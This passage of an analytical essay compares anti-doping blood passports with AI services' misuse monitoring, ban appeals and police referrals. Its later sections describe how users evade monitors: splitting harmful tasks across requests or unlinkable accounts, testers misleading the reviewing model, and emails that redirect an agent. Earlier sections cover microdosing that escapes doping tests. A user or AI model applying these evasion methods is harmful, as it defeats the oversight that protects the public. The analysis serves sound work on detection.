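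A wrongly banned user can also lose more than access. In *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, an anonymous user on OpenAI's forum argues that an honest person could lose years of chats, notes and code. The user asks for temporary limits or verification before a permanent suspension, and for a way to export data afterwards. One complaint doesn't show how often such bans happen, but the requests are sensible and most would be easy to meet.

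No court like CAS reviews these decisions. The company writes the rules, sets the alarm level, reviews the flags and hears the appeals. Sport has conflicts of interest too. A passport management unit can recommend more tests on an athlete, and its associated laboratory earns money from each one. But the athlete can at least appeal to judges whom the laboratory doesn't employ.

### What the ban and appeal figures mean

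In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It received about one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. The overturned bans came to 0.37% of all bans.

The 0.37% is not a false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that a monitor flags. Calculating that rate requires the number of innocent accounts, which these figures don't include. The figures also count bans rather than flags, so they leave out every innocent account that a reviewer cleared. And some of the bans were for violating the terms of service or the rules on supported regions, which have little to do with misuse detection.

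The 0.37% figure also isn't the share of bans that were wrong. Spammers with many disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, and the same is true of honest users who tried the service once and didn't care. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably far too high, because people who know they are innocent are presumably more likely to appeal. The true number could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million. Even those bounds aren't firm, because the company may restore an account out of leniency or because its owner has recovered it from a thief, it may wrongly reject an appeal, and some appeals will concern bans from the previous half-year.

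A random audit would give a much better estimate of how many bans are wrong. If staff who had no part in the original decisions reviewed 1,000 bans chosen at random and found 10% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. The result would still depend on the reviewers' judgement, but not on who appeals.

Reviewing 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each takes about 66,000 hours, a manageable half-year's work for 64 people. Ten minutes is far shorter than Halep's three-day hearing before CAS, but it is enough time to read an explanation and check it against the logs.

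### Legal duties to explain a ban

European Union law makes part of this process compulsory. The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, which stores content for its users, to give specific reasons when it suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision.

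Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they may not use software alone to decide a complaint. The user can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. This is the closest thing to an independent appeal, although the body's decisions don't bind the platform.

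How far this covers AI services is less clear. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act for "certain features" of Claude.ai that fall within its scope. A private conversation with a model doesn't reach the public, so the platform duties are poorly suited to it.

The duty to give reasons is hard to meet with personal limits. Telling a customer that their account scored 15 against a limit of 12.6 would be clear, but it would also show a misuser how much to cut back. This is unsettled in sport too. Goldschmidt reports that athletes can see the blood data in their passports but not the steroid data, and that some researchers want to delay access to protect the system. A service could describe the conduct instead of the score, for instance by saying that the account scanned the networks of companies it had no evident connection with. An honest customer could answer that, perhaps by producing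 a contract, but could do little to answer a score alone.

### When to tell the police

Closing an account doesn't protect anyone from a user who is planning physical violence, so the reviewer faces a second decision. The best-documented example is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the 18-year-old attacker killed eight people, wounded about 25 others and then died by suicide.

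An automated system at OpenAI had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

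The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, as the Wall Street Journal first reported and Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) recounts. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, the police confirmed to WTOP. In April 2026 Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised to the town.

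How OpenAI reached its decision is now in dispute. Lawsuits allege that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The company has also asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In December a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Once they are released, outsiders will be better able to judge how clear the warning was.

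According to OpenAI, detection and the first human review both worked. A more sensitive monitor would have changed nothing, and a personal baseline would have added little, because the content was alarming enough to be flagged without one. But the account's history might have helped with the referral decision. Seeing whether the violent scenarios were new for this user, or were becoming more specific, would have given reviewers a somewhat better basis for judging whether an attack was close.

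The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor the one account it knew it should watch. It discovered the attacker's second account only after the police had released the name.

OpenAI has since loosened its test. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria, which is plausible, although the company already knew the outcome when it applied them. The letter doesn't give the number of other accounts that the company would refer to the police under the same criteria. Far more people write about violence than commit it, so most referrals under a looser test will probably concern people who were never going to attack anyone, and who could find armed officers at their door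 as a result.

A company can act on a flag without calling the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it detects signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These measures are meant for users in distress and would do little about someone who hides a plan from family and friends.

OpenAI could use its own records to estimate how often its new test would lead to a referral. Reviewers who don't know what the users went on to do could apply the criteria to a random sample of accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content before the shooting.

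## How athletes learned to stay inside their limits

Experts can review only the cases that reach them, and an athlete who dopes in small enough amounts may never be flagged. According to *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, athletes who once used ordinary or high doses of EPO quickly switched to much lower ones as laboratories improved the direct test for the drug and the tests for its effects. Nobody has reliable records of what athletes take, so it isn't clear how many use low doses. But researchers can give small doses to volunteers and check how often the passport flags them.

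### Trials of small EPO doses

In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (2011), Ashenden, Gough and colleagues gave ten people small doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, roughly the effect of transfusing two bags of blood. The passport software flagged none of them during treatment.

A passport based on total haemoglobin would probably have flagged most of them. In the study by Astolfi and colleagues, one rider's total typically varied by 31 g. For a cyclist with, say, 900 g, 10% is 90 g, nearly three times that variation. But the actual passport measures only the concentration, which is much less steady.

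The main objection to the trial is that it has no samples from the weeks after treatment, when the OFF-score often rises. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* adds that the trial was unblinded, that it used a 99.9% range and that no expert judged the profiles. A 99% range, which is WADA's level for single readings, might have produced a few flags.

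*Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* (Wang, Durussel and colleagues, 2017) describes a later trial that did include samples from after treatment. Fourteen trained men received small doses of EPO for seven weeks and salt water for another seven, in random order. Each man gave 13 samples in each half of the trial, three of them after the last injection. The investigator who ran the passport model did not know which samples came from men on EPO.

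The passport flagged 13 of the 14 treated men. There were no false positives according to the publication's text, but its results table shows a specificity of 93%, which means one of the 14 men on placebo was falsely flagged. One false flag would not be surprising, because a clean person tested 13 times at a specificity of 99% per reading has a 12% chance of at least one. Many of the correct flags probably came from the last three samples, because haemoglobin peaked a week after the last injection and the OFF-score rose clearly only after treatment ended.

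Testers see real athletes much less often than once a week. Halep's passport has 51 valid samples from just under ten years, or about five a year. If five tests fall at random over a year, the chance that at least one falls within a given three-week period is about 26%. With 12 tests, it is 51%. An athlete who stops and restarts several times a year gives testers more such periods, but they would still catch far fewer than 13 in 14 with the passport unless they knew when to test.

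Ordinary doses are easier to detect. In the 2019 trial, each evaluator picked out 21 of the 23 cyclists on EPO, which is the 91.3% sensitivity mentioned earlier. But one evaluator rated only 14 of the 23 (61%) as positive and the other only 15 (65%), and they rated the rest of the 21 as suspicious. One cyclist whom both missed had readings that varied about as much as those of someone on placebo. The researchers did not have access to WADA's software, so they imitated it in a spreadsheet. They also took samples as little as two weeks apart, and warn that this may have let the personal limits rise with the readings.

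Two other trials combined high and small doses. In *Temporal changes in physiology and haematology in response to high- and micro-doses*, Clark, Woolford and colleagues (2017) gave 16 people high doses for two weeks, then kept eight of them on small doses for another three weeks. The small doses preserved the physical gains. All 16 people had at least one suspicious value, but because they all started on high doses, the trial can't show whether small doses alone would have had the same result.

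The trial in *EPO and the athlete biological passport* (2022) has a similar weakness. Red blood cells live for around 120 days, so higher doses of EPO early in the study may have caused some of the software's later flags. Twelve recreational athletes took the higher doses, stopped for ten days and then took small ones. The software flagged 49% of samples from the first phase and the break, and 24% of those from the small-dose phase and the weeks after it. It was still flagging samples on day 70, the last day of the study. It flagged only one sample from the placebo group.

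Small doses therefore make a flag less likely in any one sample, but the athlete can still be detected, and the doses still improve performance. *Microdoses of Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Enhance Time Trial Performance in Trained Males* (2022) reports on 48 men and women, some of whom took small doses for four weeks. Among those who took them, total haemoglobin rose by 6.7% and average power in a time trial by 4.1%, while neither changed in the placebo group. On a flat road, where air resistance is the main obstacle, 4.1% more power gives about 1.3% more speed, which saves about 47 seconds over an hour. The gain varied a lot between people, and it might be smaller in elite athletes than in these volunteers, who ranged from recreational to trained.

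Altitude training makes small doses of EPO harder to identify. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* reviews studies of both and reports that altitude training raised total haemoglobin by an average of 4.7% in studies where the rise was significant, compared with 6.7% for small doses of EPO. The review concludes that the two are hardly distinguishable in the blood markers.

### Small transfusions and low doses of testosterone

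An athlete who transfuses their own stored blood leaves no foreign drug to detect, and a small amount is enough to improve performance. Well-trained young men improved by 4.7% in a cycling time trial after receiving about half a bag of blood, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Small Amount of Blood Doping*.

The passport does poorly at detecting small transfusions of a person's own blood. *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection of Autologous Blood* (Andersen, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 23 people gave blood and received a small part of it back four weeks later, while 24 others did neither. In the six days after the transfusion, the passport had a sensitivity of 29% at a specificity of 99%. It detected the original donation in 63% of the people who gave blood. Sampling ended after six days, so the study may have missed some later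 effects of the transfusion.

A rate of 29% is about what legal altitude training produces. In four of the review's altitude studies, 26–32% of participants had abnormal passport markers. A reviewer could therefore learn very little from such a flag without knowing whether the athlete had been at altitude.

Reading the whole profile seems to work better than relying on the software alone. Andersen and colleagues cite a trial of larger transfusions in which the software detected 20% of the cyclists, while an expert who followed their profiles over a season, without knowing who had received blood, detected 80%. This is a reason to worry about WADA's rule change in January 2027, after which an unusual series of readings will no longer go to an expert automatically.

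The evidence on testosterone is less detailed. *Urinary Steroid Profile in Elite Female Athletes in Relation to Serum Androgens* reports that personal limits are more likely than population limits to detect low doses in men. *Alternatives to serum testing for transdermal testosterone monitoring* (2026) still describes low doses as difficult to detect, though small amounts absorbed through the skin raise testosterone proportionally more in saliva than in blood or urine.

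The isotope test that can follow an unusual steroid profile can also miss doping, because some black-market products have almost the same isotope ratio as natural testosterone, as *Detection of Testosterone Esters in Urine* points out. One proposed remedy is a personal baseline for each athlete's isotope ratio. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* explains that this ratio varies less within a person than the current steroid markers do, so a smaller departure would stand out. However, the current thresholds could cause more false positives if laboratories used the test to screen everyone.

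### Gene-expression markers

Another response to micro-dosing is to look for markers that react more strongly to small doses. When the body makes more red cells, certain genes become more active, and a laboratory can measure this activity from the amount of RNA (the working copies of a gene) in the blood. Wang and colleagues applied the adaptive model to 41 such genes in the same 14 men. The table compares three of them with the passport's primary markers. Sensitivity is the share of men on EPO with at least one reading outside their limits, and specificity is the share of men on placebo with none.

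| Marker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 79% | 93% |
| OFF-score | 93% | 93% |
| *BCL2L1* gene | 93% | 93% |
| *CSDA* gene | 93% | 93% |
| *ALAS2* gene | 100% | 79% |

The best genes only equalled the OFF-score, which is not very surprising because much of the RNA comes from reticulocytes, and these are already part of the OFF-score. *ALAS2* caught the last man, but it also flagged three of the 14 on placebo. The genes are also no more individual than haemoglobin, since their average variances give an index of individuality of about 0.8.

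The genes may still help with athletes who respond unusually. The one man the passport missed showed signs of iron deficiency, and 25 of the 41 genes flagged him. About nine would have done so by chance, based on how often the genes flagged men on placebo. But genes that all follow red-cell production tend to rise and fall together, so the 25 flags are much weaker evidence than 25 independent flags would be.

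Andersen and colleagues tested whether *ALAS2* could detect small transfusions. It flagged 42% of the samples taken after a transfusion, but also 8% of those from the placebo group. With six samples per person and independent errors, about 40% of clean people would be falsely flagged at least once.

Two investigators also read each person's complete series without knowing who had received blood. They correctly classified 22 of the 23 people with transfusions and 23 of the 24 without. But they probably did so by recognising the earlier blood donation, which the series included. *ALAS2* rose to 2.7 times its usual level after the donation, while the average did not change noticeably after the transfusion. The investigators also had five samples from the four weeks after the donation, more than most testers would get, and an honest blood donor would have produced the same pattern.

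Altitude may be less of a problem for these genes than for the existing markers. Loria, Cox and colleagues found in *The use of RNA‐based 5'‐aminolevulinate synthase 2 biomarkers in dried blood spots* (2021) that *ALAS2* was sensitive enough to distinguish small doses of EPO from low-oxygen exposure. Wang and colleagues were more cautious because several of the genes they studied, including *ALAS2*, tended to change in elite runners at altitude, although the changes fell just short of statistical significance.

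Laboratories have already measured the genes in real athletes. *Comparison between standard hematological parameters and blood doping biomarkers* covers athletes monitored by Swiss Sport Integrity, the national anti-doping agency. In one case, *ALAS2* rose although the athlete had declared no time at altitude. A second gene, *CA1*, did not rise, which made EPO unlikely, and a repeat analysis ruled out a measurement error. Blood loss or another drug could have been the cause. Anti-doping bodies have had well over a decade to study the innocent causes of a high OFF-score, and they would have to study the innocent causes of a change in each new marker before basing a case on it.

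These genes are not yet among the passport's markers. In 2026, *Comparison of Dried Blood Spot Sampling Methods for RNA‐Based Biomarker Measurement* still describes *ALAS2* and *CA1* as markers that "may enhance" it. Their biggest advantage could be that a few drops of fingertip blood, dried on a card, keep at room temperature and can be posted, while WADA recommends analysing a passport sample within 36 hours. Because these samples would be cheaper, testers could take more of them, and when athletes take small doses, the number of samples may matter more than the choice of marker.

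The immature reticulocyte fraction, the share of reticulocytes that are very young, would be easier to add. The blood analysers that passport laboratories use can already measure it, and short-term changes in plasma volume don't affect it.

### What the passport achieves without a flag

The passport restricts how much an athlete can take even when it catches nobody, because a personal limit usually leaves far less room than the old common one. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) explains that too many red cells thicken the blood and raise the risk of clots, so a smaller increase in red cells is also less dangerous. But athletes still gain from small doses and half-bags of blood, which suggests that the restriction removes only part of the benefit of doping.

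The passport can also direct urine tests to the athletes most likely to fail them. Random tests are rarely positive. Between 2012 and 2017, laboratories tested 200,451 urine samples for EPO and similar drugs, and 305 (0.15%) were positive. Suppose 14% of athletes are doping and a urine test catches a doper 20% of the time. A hundred tests of random athletes would produce about three positives. If testers instead choose athletes with flagged passports, and 89% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example, a hundred tests would produce about 18.

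That calculation assumes the urine test works equally well in both groups, which is doubtful. In the cyclist trial, the standard test caught nearly everyone a few days after an injection and almost nobody two weeks later. The passport's clearest signal often comes after the athlete has stopped, when little of the drug is left to find. If the test then catches only 5% of dopers, a hundred targeted tests would produce four or five positives, hardly more than a hundred random tests would. Testers would probably do better to return without warning over the following months, in case the athlete starts again.

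A high reticulocyte count is a more timely signal, and it can already prompt a laboratory to test for EPO. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the reticulocyte percentage rose soon after the first injection and stayed high for four weeks. A urine sample with no detectable EPO can also be a sign of doping. The laboratory found no EPO, natural or manufactured, in 17 of the cyclists' urine samples, and 14 of those samples came from cyclists who were taking it.

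An AI service that uses flags to choose accounts for closer checks can examine an account's requests from the weeks before the flag, if it has kept them. Drug testers lack this advantage because they can't go back and collect a urine sample that would have been positive last month.

Performance can also guide the choice of whom to test, and athletes can't hide it by keeping their blood values within limits. Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive performance as a discriminator of doping status in elite athletes*, modelled the results of more than 12,000 sprinters and 800-metre runners. They scored each athlete by how unusual the past year's improvement was for someone of that age. At best, an athlete who later received a doping sanction had a higher score than one who did not 78–80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is uncertain because there were at most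 26 sanctioned athletes at any one age. It may also be too low, since some of the athletes without a sanction were presumably doping. The score is useful for choosing whom to test but much too weak to support a charge, because young athletes often improve suddenly without doping.

Published counts of sanctions resulting from the passport differ widely. The figure mentioned earlier was more than 180, but *Fighting Doping in Elite Sports* reports more than 700 sanctions "linked to" passport monitoring in its first ten years, a figure it attributes to WADA. The larger figure probably includes positive drug tests that were prompted by an unusual passport. If so, the passport has caught more athletes by prompting other tests than by providing the evidence itself.

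### Has the passport deterred doping?

The best evidence of deterrence comes from reticulocyte levels in professional cyclists between 2001 and 2009. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* (Puchowicz, Mizelman and colleagues, 2018) summarises it. At first, an unusual number of riders had very high levels, which EPO causes while a rider is taking it. These became rarer after the direct test for EPO was introduced. Very low levels, which occur after a rider stops taking EPO or receives a transfusion, then became more common. The very low levels also became rarer when cycling introduced the passport in 2008.

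Riders seem to have changed their behaviour each time the testing changed. But a fall in extreme values could mean that fewer riders were doping or that they had switched to smaller doses, and reticulocytes alone can't show which. The data also end only a year or two after the passport began. The Operación Puerto investigation of 2006 had already frightened people in the sport, and some riders may have stopped doping, or become more careful, because of the police.

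Race results are harder to interpret. Puchowicz and colleagues report that the speeds of the best professional cyclists rose quickly after EPO appeared in the late 1980s and declined after 2004. Times over 5 and 10 kilometres on the track stopped improving around 2005. The decline and the plateau both began at least three years before the passport, so it can't have started them, although it may have helped sustain them. Better direct tests for EPO are a more likely cause.

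*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* claims that the passport deters doping, based on a study that found an association between its introduction and the performances of elite female runners. Bans alone could produce such an association, because removing the fastest dopers from the results makes the remaining times slower even if nobody else is deterred. Training methods, tactics and equipment also change. New running shoes, for instance, could hide a fall in doping by making everyone faster.

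The fall in the share of positive drug tests, from 1.76% in 2012 to 0.77% in 2021, is equally ambiguous. Hopker and colleagues, who report the figures, take them as a reason to question how well testers choose their targets, but less doping would also lower the share. Blood samples from the 2013 World Championships suggest that any deterrence was far from complete, since an estimated 15% of endurance athletes there were blood doping four years after WADA adopted the passport.

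Comparing sports that adopted the passport in different years would be a stronger test. If extreme blood values fell in each sport soon after it adopted the passport, general trends would be a poor explanation. The comparison would require blood data from before the passport, which few sports collected as thoroughly as cycling did. Even then, it would show only whether athletes had moved away from large doses.

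### What athletes can see of their own values

The proposal to delay athletes' access to their blood data comes from a concern that athletes who know their last few readings can judge how much their values can change without being flagged.

Delaying access would probably make this harder for only some athletes. A blood count is a routine medical test, and the principles of the adaptive model are public. For the cyclist trial, researchers built a rough version without WADA's help. An athlete with a willing doctor could do the same, so the delay would mostly affect those with less money and support. It would also make it harder for innocent athletes to notice an illness or prepare a defence.

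There is little direct evidence on whether seeing the values helps an athlete avoid detection. In the cyclist trial, a doctor adjusted the doses to each cyclist's blood values, and the evaluators still picked out 21 of 23. But the doctor was aiming for a 10–15% rise in haemoglobin, not trying to stay inside the passport's limits. A fairer test would give two groups small doses and adjust the doses to passport readings in only one group.

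Testers can make the passport harder to evade by visiting at unpredictable times. An athlete who knows every past reading still has to guess when the next sample will be taken, and the trials suggest that athletes risk being caught in the weeks after a course of EPO, even when the doses are small.

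## How monitors that keep a user's history fare against users who adapt

Athletes adapted to the passport by taking smaller doses. People who misuse an AI service can similarly make each request less conspicuous, and researchers have responded with monitors that keep a user's history and judge the requests together. Most published tests of these monitors use simulated users, and nearly all the monitors look for signs of harm rather than changes in the user's behaviour.

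### Simulated users with up to 400 requests

The closest test is a 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, which they have since revised. It starts with 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and that a weak model without safeguards got wrong. The weak model split each question into smaller ones that look innocent, and the benchmark counts these as harmful requests. The harmless requests come from splitting an older set of questions, which leading models almost always answer. Both kinds of request cover similar subjects, so they are probably harder to tell apart than an attacker's requests and a typical customer's.

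A simulated harmful user's history mixes harmful and harmless requests at random, while an honest user's history contains only harmless ones. Each history has 10 to 400 requests, and the benchmark assumes the service knows that all the requests in a history come from the same user.

One monitor reads only the latest requests, about 30 in the researchers' example, because a classifier can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The other scores every request separately and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the whole history. A language model then reads those 30 and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service refuses all the user's later requests.

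The results use AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier that the researchers had trained on similar requests, had an AUC of 0.76 for single requests and only 0.79 when it judged users by their 30 most suspicious requests. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, the same change raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because a stronger model is better at detecting how separate requests fit together.

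These gains are measured against judging requests one at a time, not against reading the latest 30 requests. The comparison is also rough, because ranking requests and ranking users are different tasks.

A service needs a strict alarm level to limit false flags. If the scores of harmful and honest users followed normal distributions with the same spread, this monitor, with its AUC of 0.86, would catch about 21% of harmful users at a specificity of 99% and only 6% at 99.9%. Even at 99.9%, the service with 100 million accounts in the earlier example would have about 100,000 false flags.

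### Harmful requests among many harmless ones

The monitor that kept a user's latest requests worked well when half of the user's requests were harmful. It failed when harmful requests were rare, because harmless ones filled most of what it could read. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead should help, and a rough calculation shows how much.

Suppose 4 of a user's 400 requests are harmful and come at random times. The latest 30 requests include at least two of the four only 3% of the time. If each request is scored for suspicion, and the scores are normally distributed with an AUC of 0.76, the 30 most suspicious requests include at least two about 39% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the language model would still usually get at most one harmful request, which may be too little to reveal a plan.

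Brown and colleagues found that precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell for every monitor as harmful requests became rarer. At a sensitivity of 90%, they also compared judging single requests with keeping the 30 most suspicious requests.

| Harmful share of a harmful user's requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
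| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | below 0.1% | 17.4% |

The monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests seems to hold up far better, with almost the same precision when 1 in 4,000 of a harmful user's requests were harmful as when 1 in 10 were, but this may mostly reflect how many of the simulated users were harmful. If the histories again had at most 400 requests, at least nine in ten "harmful" users at the lower rate would have made no harmful request, and no monitor could tell them from honest users.

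Even at face value, the published results show that more than four in five of this monitor's flags were wrong. The table has a column labelled as the false positive rate, but its values are 100% minus the precision, so it doesn't give the monitor's specificity. A service would need the specificity to predict how many honest customers the monitor would flag.

### Testers who could see the scores

A simulated user doesn't learn from being caught. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) also had people try to get past a monitor. The monitor groups similar requests from all users and adds up the suspicion in each group. When a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model reads its requests together. This lets the monitor detect some tasks that a user has spread over several accounts.

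Before the human trial, the researchers hid split hacking tasks in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor that keeps a user's history caught 81–87% of the tasks and interrupted 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 75% at a similar rate of false flags. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the history-keeping monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, with false flags in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

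According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage narrows when harmless traffic becomes very large. The figures above don't show this directly because the false-flag rates differ. A ratio of a hundred to one is also much lower than on a real service, where harmless conversations may outnumber harmful ones by ten thousand to one or more. At ten thousand to one, a monitor with a 1.5% false-flag rate would interrupt 150 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic.

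Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making over 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions. They could see its scores and groups, much as an athlete can track their own blood values with a doctor's help. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead the language model that reads the groups, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation.

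When the testers adapted, they tended to reuse variations of the same approach, even under new user names, so the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This suggests that a history is most useful against someone who keeps trying, and that a misuser who succeeds at the first attempt leaves much less evidence for a monitor to use.

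The testers also exposed two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes ended up in separate groups, which delayed review, and ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory for too long, which caused false flags. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems, so the catch rates come from a monitor that was improving during the trial. They still expect that a determined attacker could hide some tasks.

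Monitors that keep a user's history depend on linking related requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor can stop tasks split across several requests if it can group one user's requests. When requests could not be grouped and users learned from being blocked, none of the monitors they tested stayed effective within strict limits on false blocks.

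### When harm begins

The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues scores whether a monitor raises a flag and when it first does so, because catching misuse is more useful before the harm is done. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on the benchmark's roughly 6,200 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent at work. Each transcript is one conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test how monitors use a user's history over weeks.

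In a harmful transcript, the first flag is on time if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it carries out the user's overall goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords, and it mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

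The table covers tasks that users split into steps. For the last two columns, each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, in the light of the conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
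| Quotations that another model has picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Judging intent from the whole conversation caught the most misuse but had the worst timing. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

Almost all the badly timed flags were early, which is much better than late because a service that blocks at the first flag would still prevent the harm. But the service would be acting on preparatory steps that an honest user might also take, and a reviewer might find little to justify a ban. Early flags are therefore a better reason to watch a conversation more closely than to close the account.

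Most of the models used as monitors also flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false flags because no harm followed. Flagging such transcripts is less clearly a mistake when judging an account, since a request that the agent refused still shows what the user wanted.

Nearly half the transcripts involve a different threat, in which the harmful instruction comes from outside, such as in an email the agent reads. On these, the monitor that scored the intent of the whole conversation did little better than chance (an AUC of 0.52), while the one that scored the agent's current action reached 0.985. An account monitor also needs to distinguish these attacks from misuse by the customer, because an email that misleads a customer's agent may make the account's misuse score jump although the customer has done nothing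 wrong.

In the split tasks, a median of 10 messages separated the first harmful step from the goal, and an agent can get through that many in minutes. A weekly personal limit would be too slow to stop such a task, though it might help stop the next one.

### Accumulated suspicion and departure from one's own past

Like the passport, the monitor that keeps a user's 30 most suspicious requests uses past records, but to accumulate evidence of harm rather than to establish what is normal for that user.

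The difference is largest for honest users with long histories. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives a high score to 1% of a programmer's requests. After 400 requests, the 30 most suspicious include 4 such mistakes. After 3,000 requests, all 30 could be mistakes, and the list might look like a persistent misuser's. The benchmark's histories were too short to show this, but the false flags from ambiguous requests in the human trial may have been an early sign of it. With a passport, a longer history doesn't raise the risk of a false flag at the next reading.

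A personal baseline would also reduce repeated checks of legitimate work. If about 300 of the 1,000 weekly requests from the security firm in the first example look suspicious, the firm's list fills up within a day. A language model might recognise the work as legitimate, but it would have to do so every time it read the list. With a personal baseline, the firm's ordinary weeks stay within its own limit.

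The student's sudden rise exceeds the personal limit but adds only a few entries to the list. Because the list ranks requests by suspicion rather than date, it doesn't show whether nine suspicious requests came in one week or over a year.

However, a service that relied only on personal baselines would miss a lot of misuse. The misuser in the earlier example, whose score stays at 20 from the first week, would probably never exceed the personal limit, whereas a list of 30 suspicious requests would fill up after about 150 requests if a fifth of them looked suspicious. A baseline also reduces each week to a number, so it can't show that three innocent-looking questions belong to one plan. And when a user makes every request look more innocent, the score that the baseline relies on falls.

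Using personal baselines together with a standard shared by all users seems better than choosing between them, as long as an account's history can't excuse clearly harmful requests. A personal baseline could add flags for any account but remove them only for customers whose business the service has checked.

### Personal baselines already in use

*Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* (Lu, Johnson and Kumar) describes a commercial tool from Cloudflare that is the closest equivalent to a passport for AI traffic. It monitors the cost of each session for businesses that route their staff's AI requests through Cloudflare's network. A session can trigger an alert only if it costs more than twice the level that 95% of the account's sessions stayed below in the last 30 days. It must also be among the most expensive 1% of sessions in the company, which at Cloudflare itself means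 at least $200. Alerts go to an administrator and do not block anything.

Combining the two limits avoids alerts about trivial sums, but it gives up much of the personal limit's sensitivity. Lu and colleagues give the example of an automated agent that has always spent $5 a session and then spends $50. A $200 floor would prevent this tenfold jump from raising an alert. The tool is suited to detecting the use of stolen credentials and runaway agents, because both can be expensive. Cost would show very little about a user who asks a few cheap questions about making a weapon.

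The baseline also adjusts quickly. For an account with 150 sessions in 30 days, eight expensive sessions are more than 5% of the total, which is enough to raise its 95th percentile. Unless the tool excludes flagged sessions from the calculation, the alerts would stop soon afterwards, even if nobody had investigated them.

Cloudflare gives no figures for how much misuse the tool catches or how many of its alerts are false. SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Targets ‘Agentic’ Insider Risk With Expanded AI Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports that Exabeam, a security company, also sells baselines for the use of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, but it includes no test results.

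*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests detectors on a simulated company network with 200 staff, which gives some idea of what to expect in AI services. A separate baseline for each combination of user or program, database table and hour caught 29 of 39 bulk data thefts that the other detectors had missed. Detectors that raised an alert on any single signal found many attacks, but they also raised hundreds or thousands of false alarms a day. Combining weak signals about the same person or program, and giving more weight to rare ones, caught 49% of all attacks with ten false alarms a day. An AI service would probably also have to combine several markers before sending anything to a reviewer.

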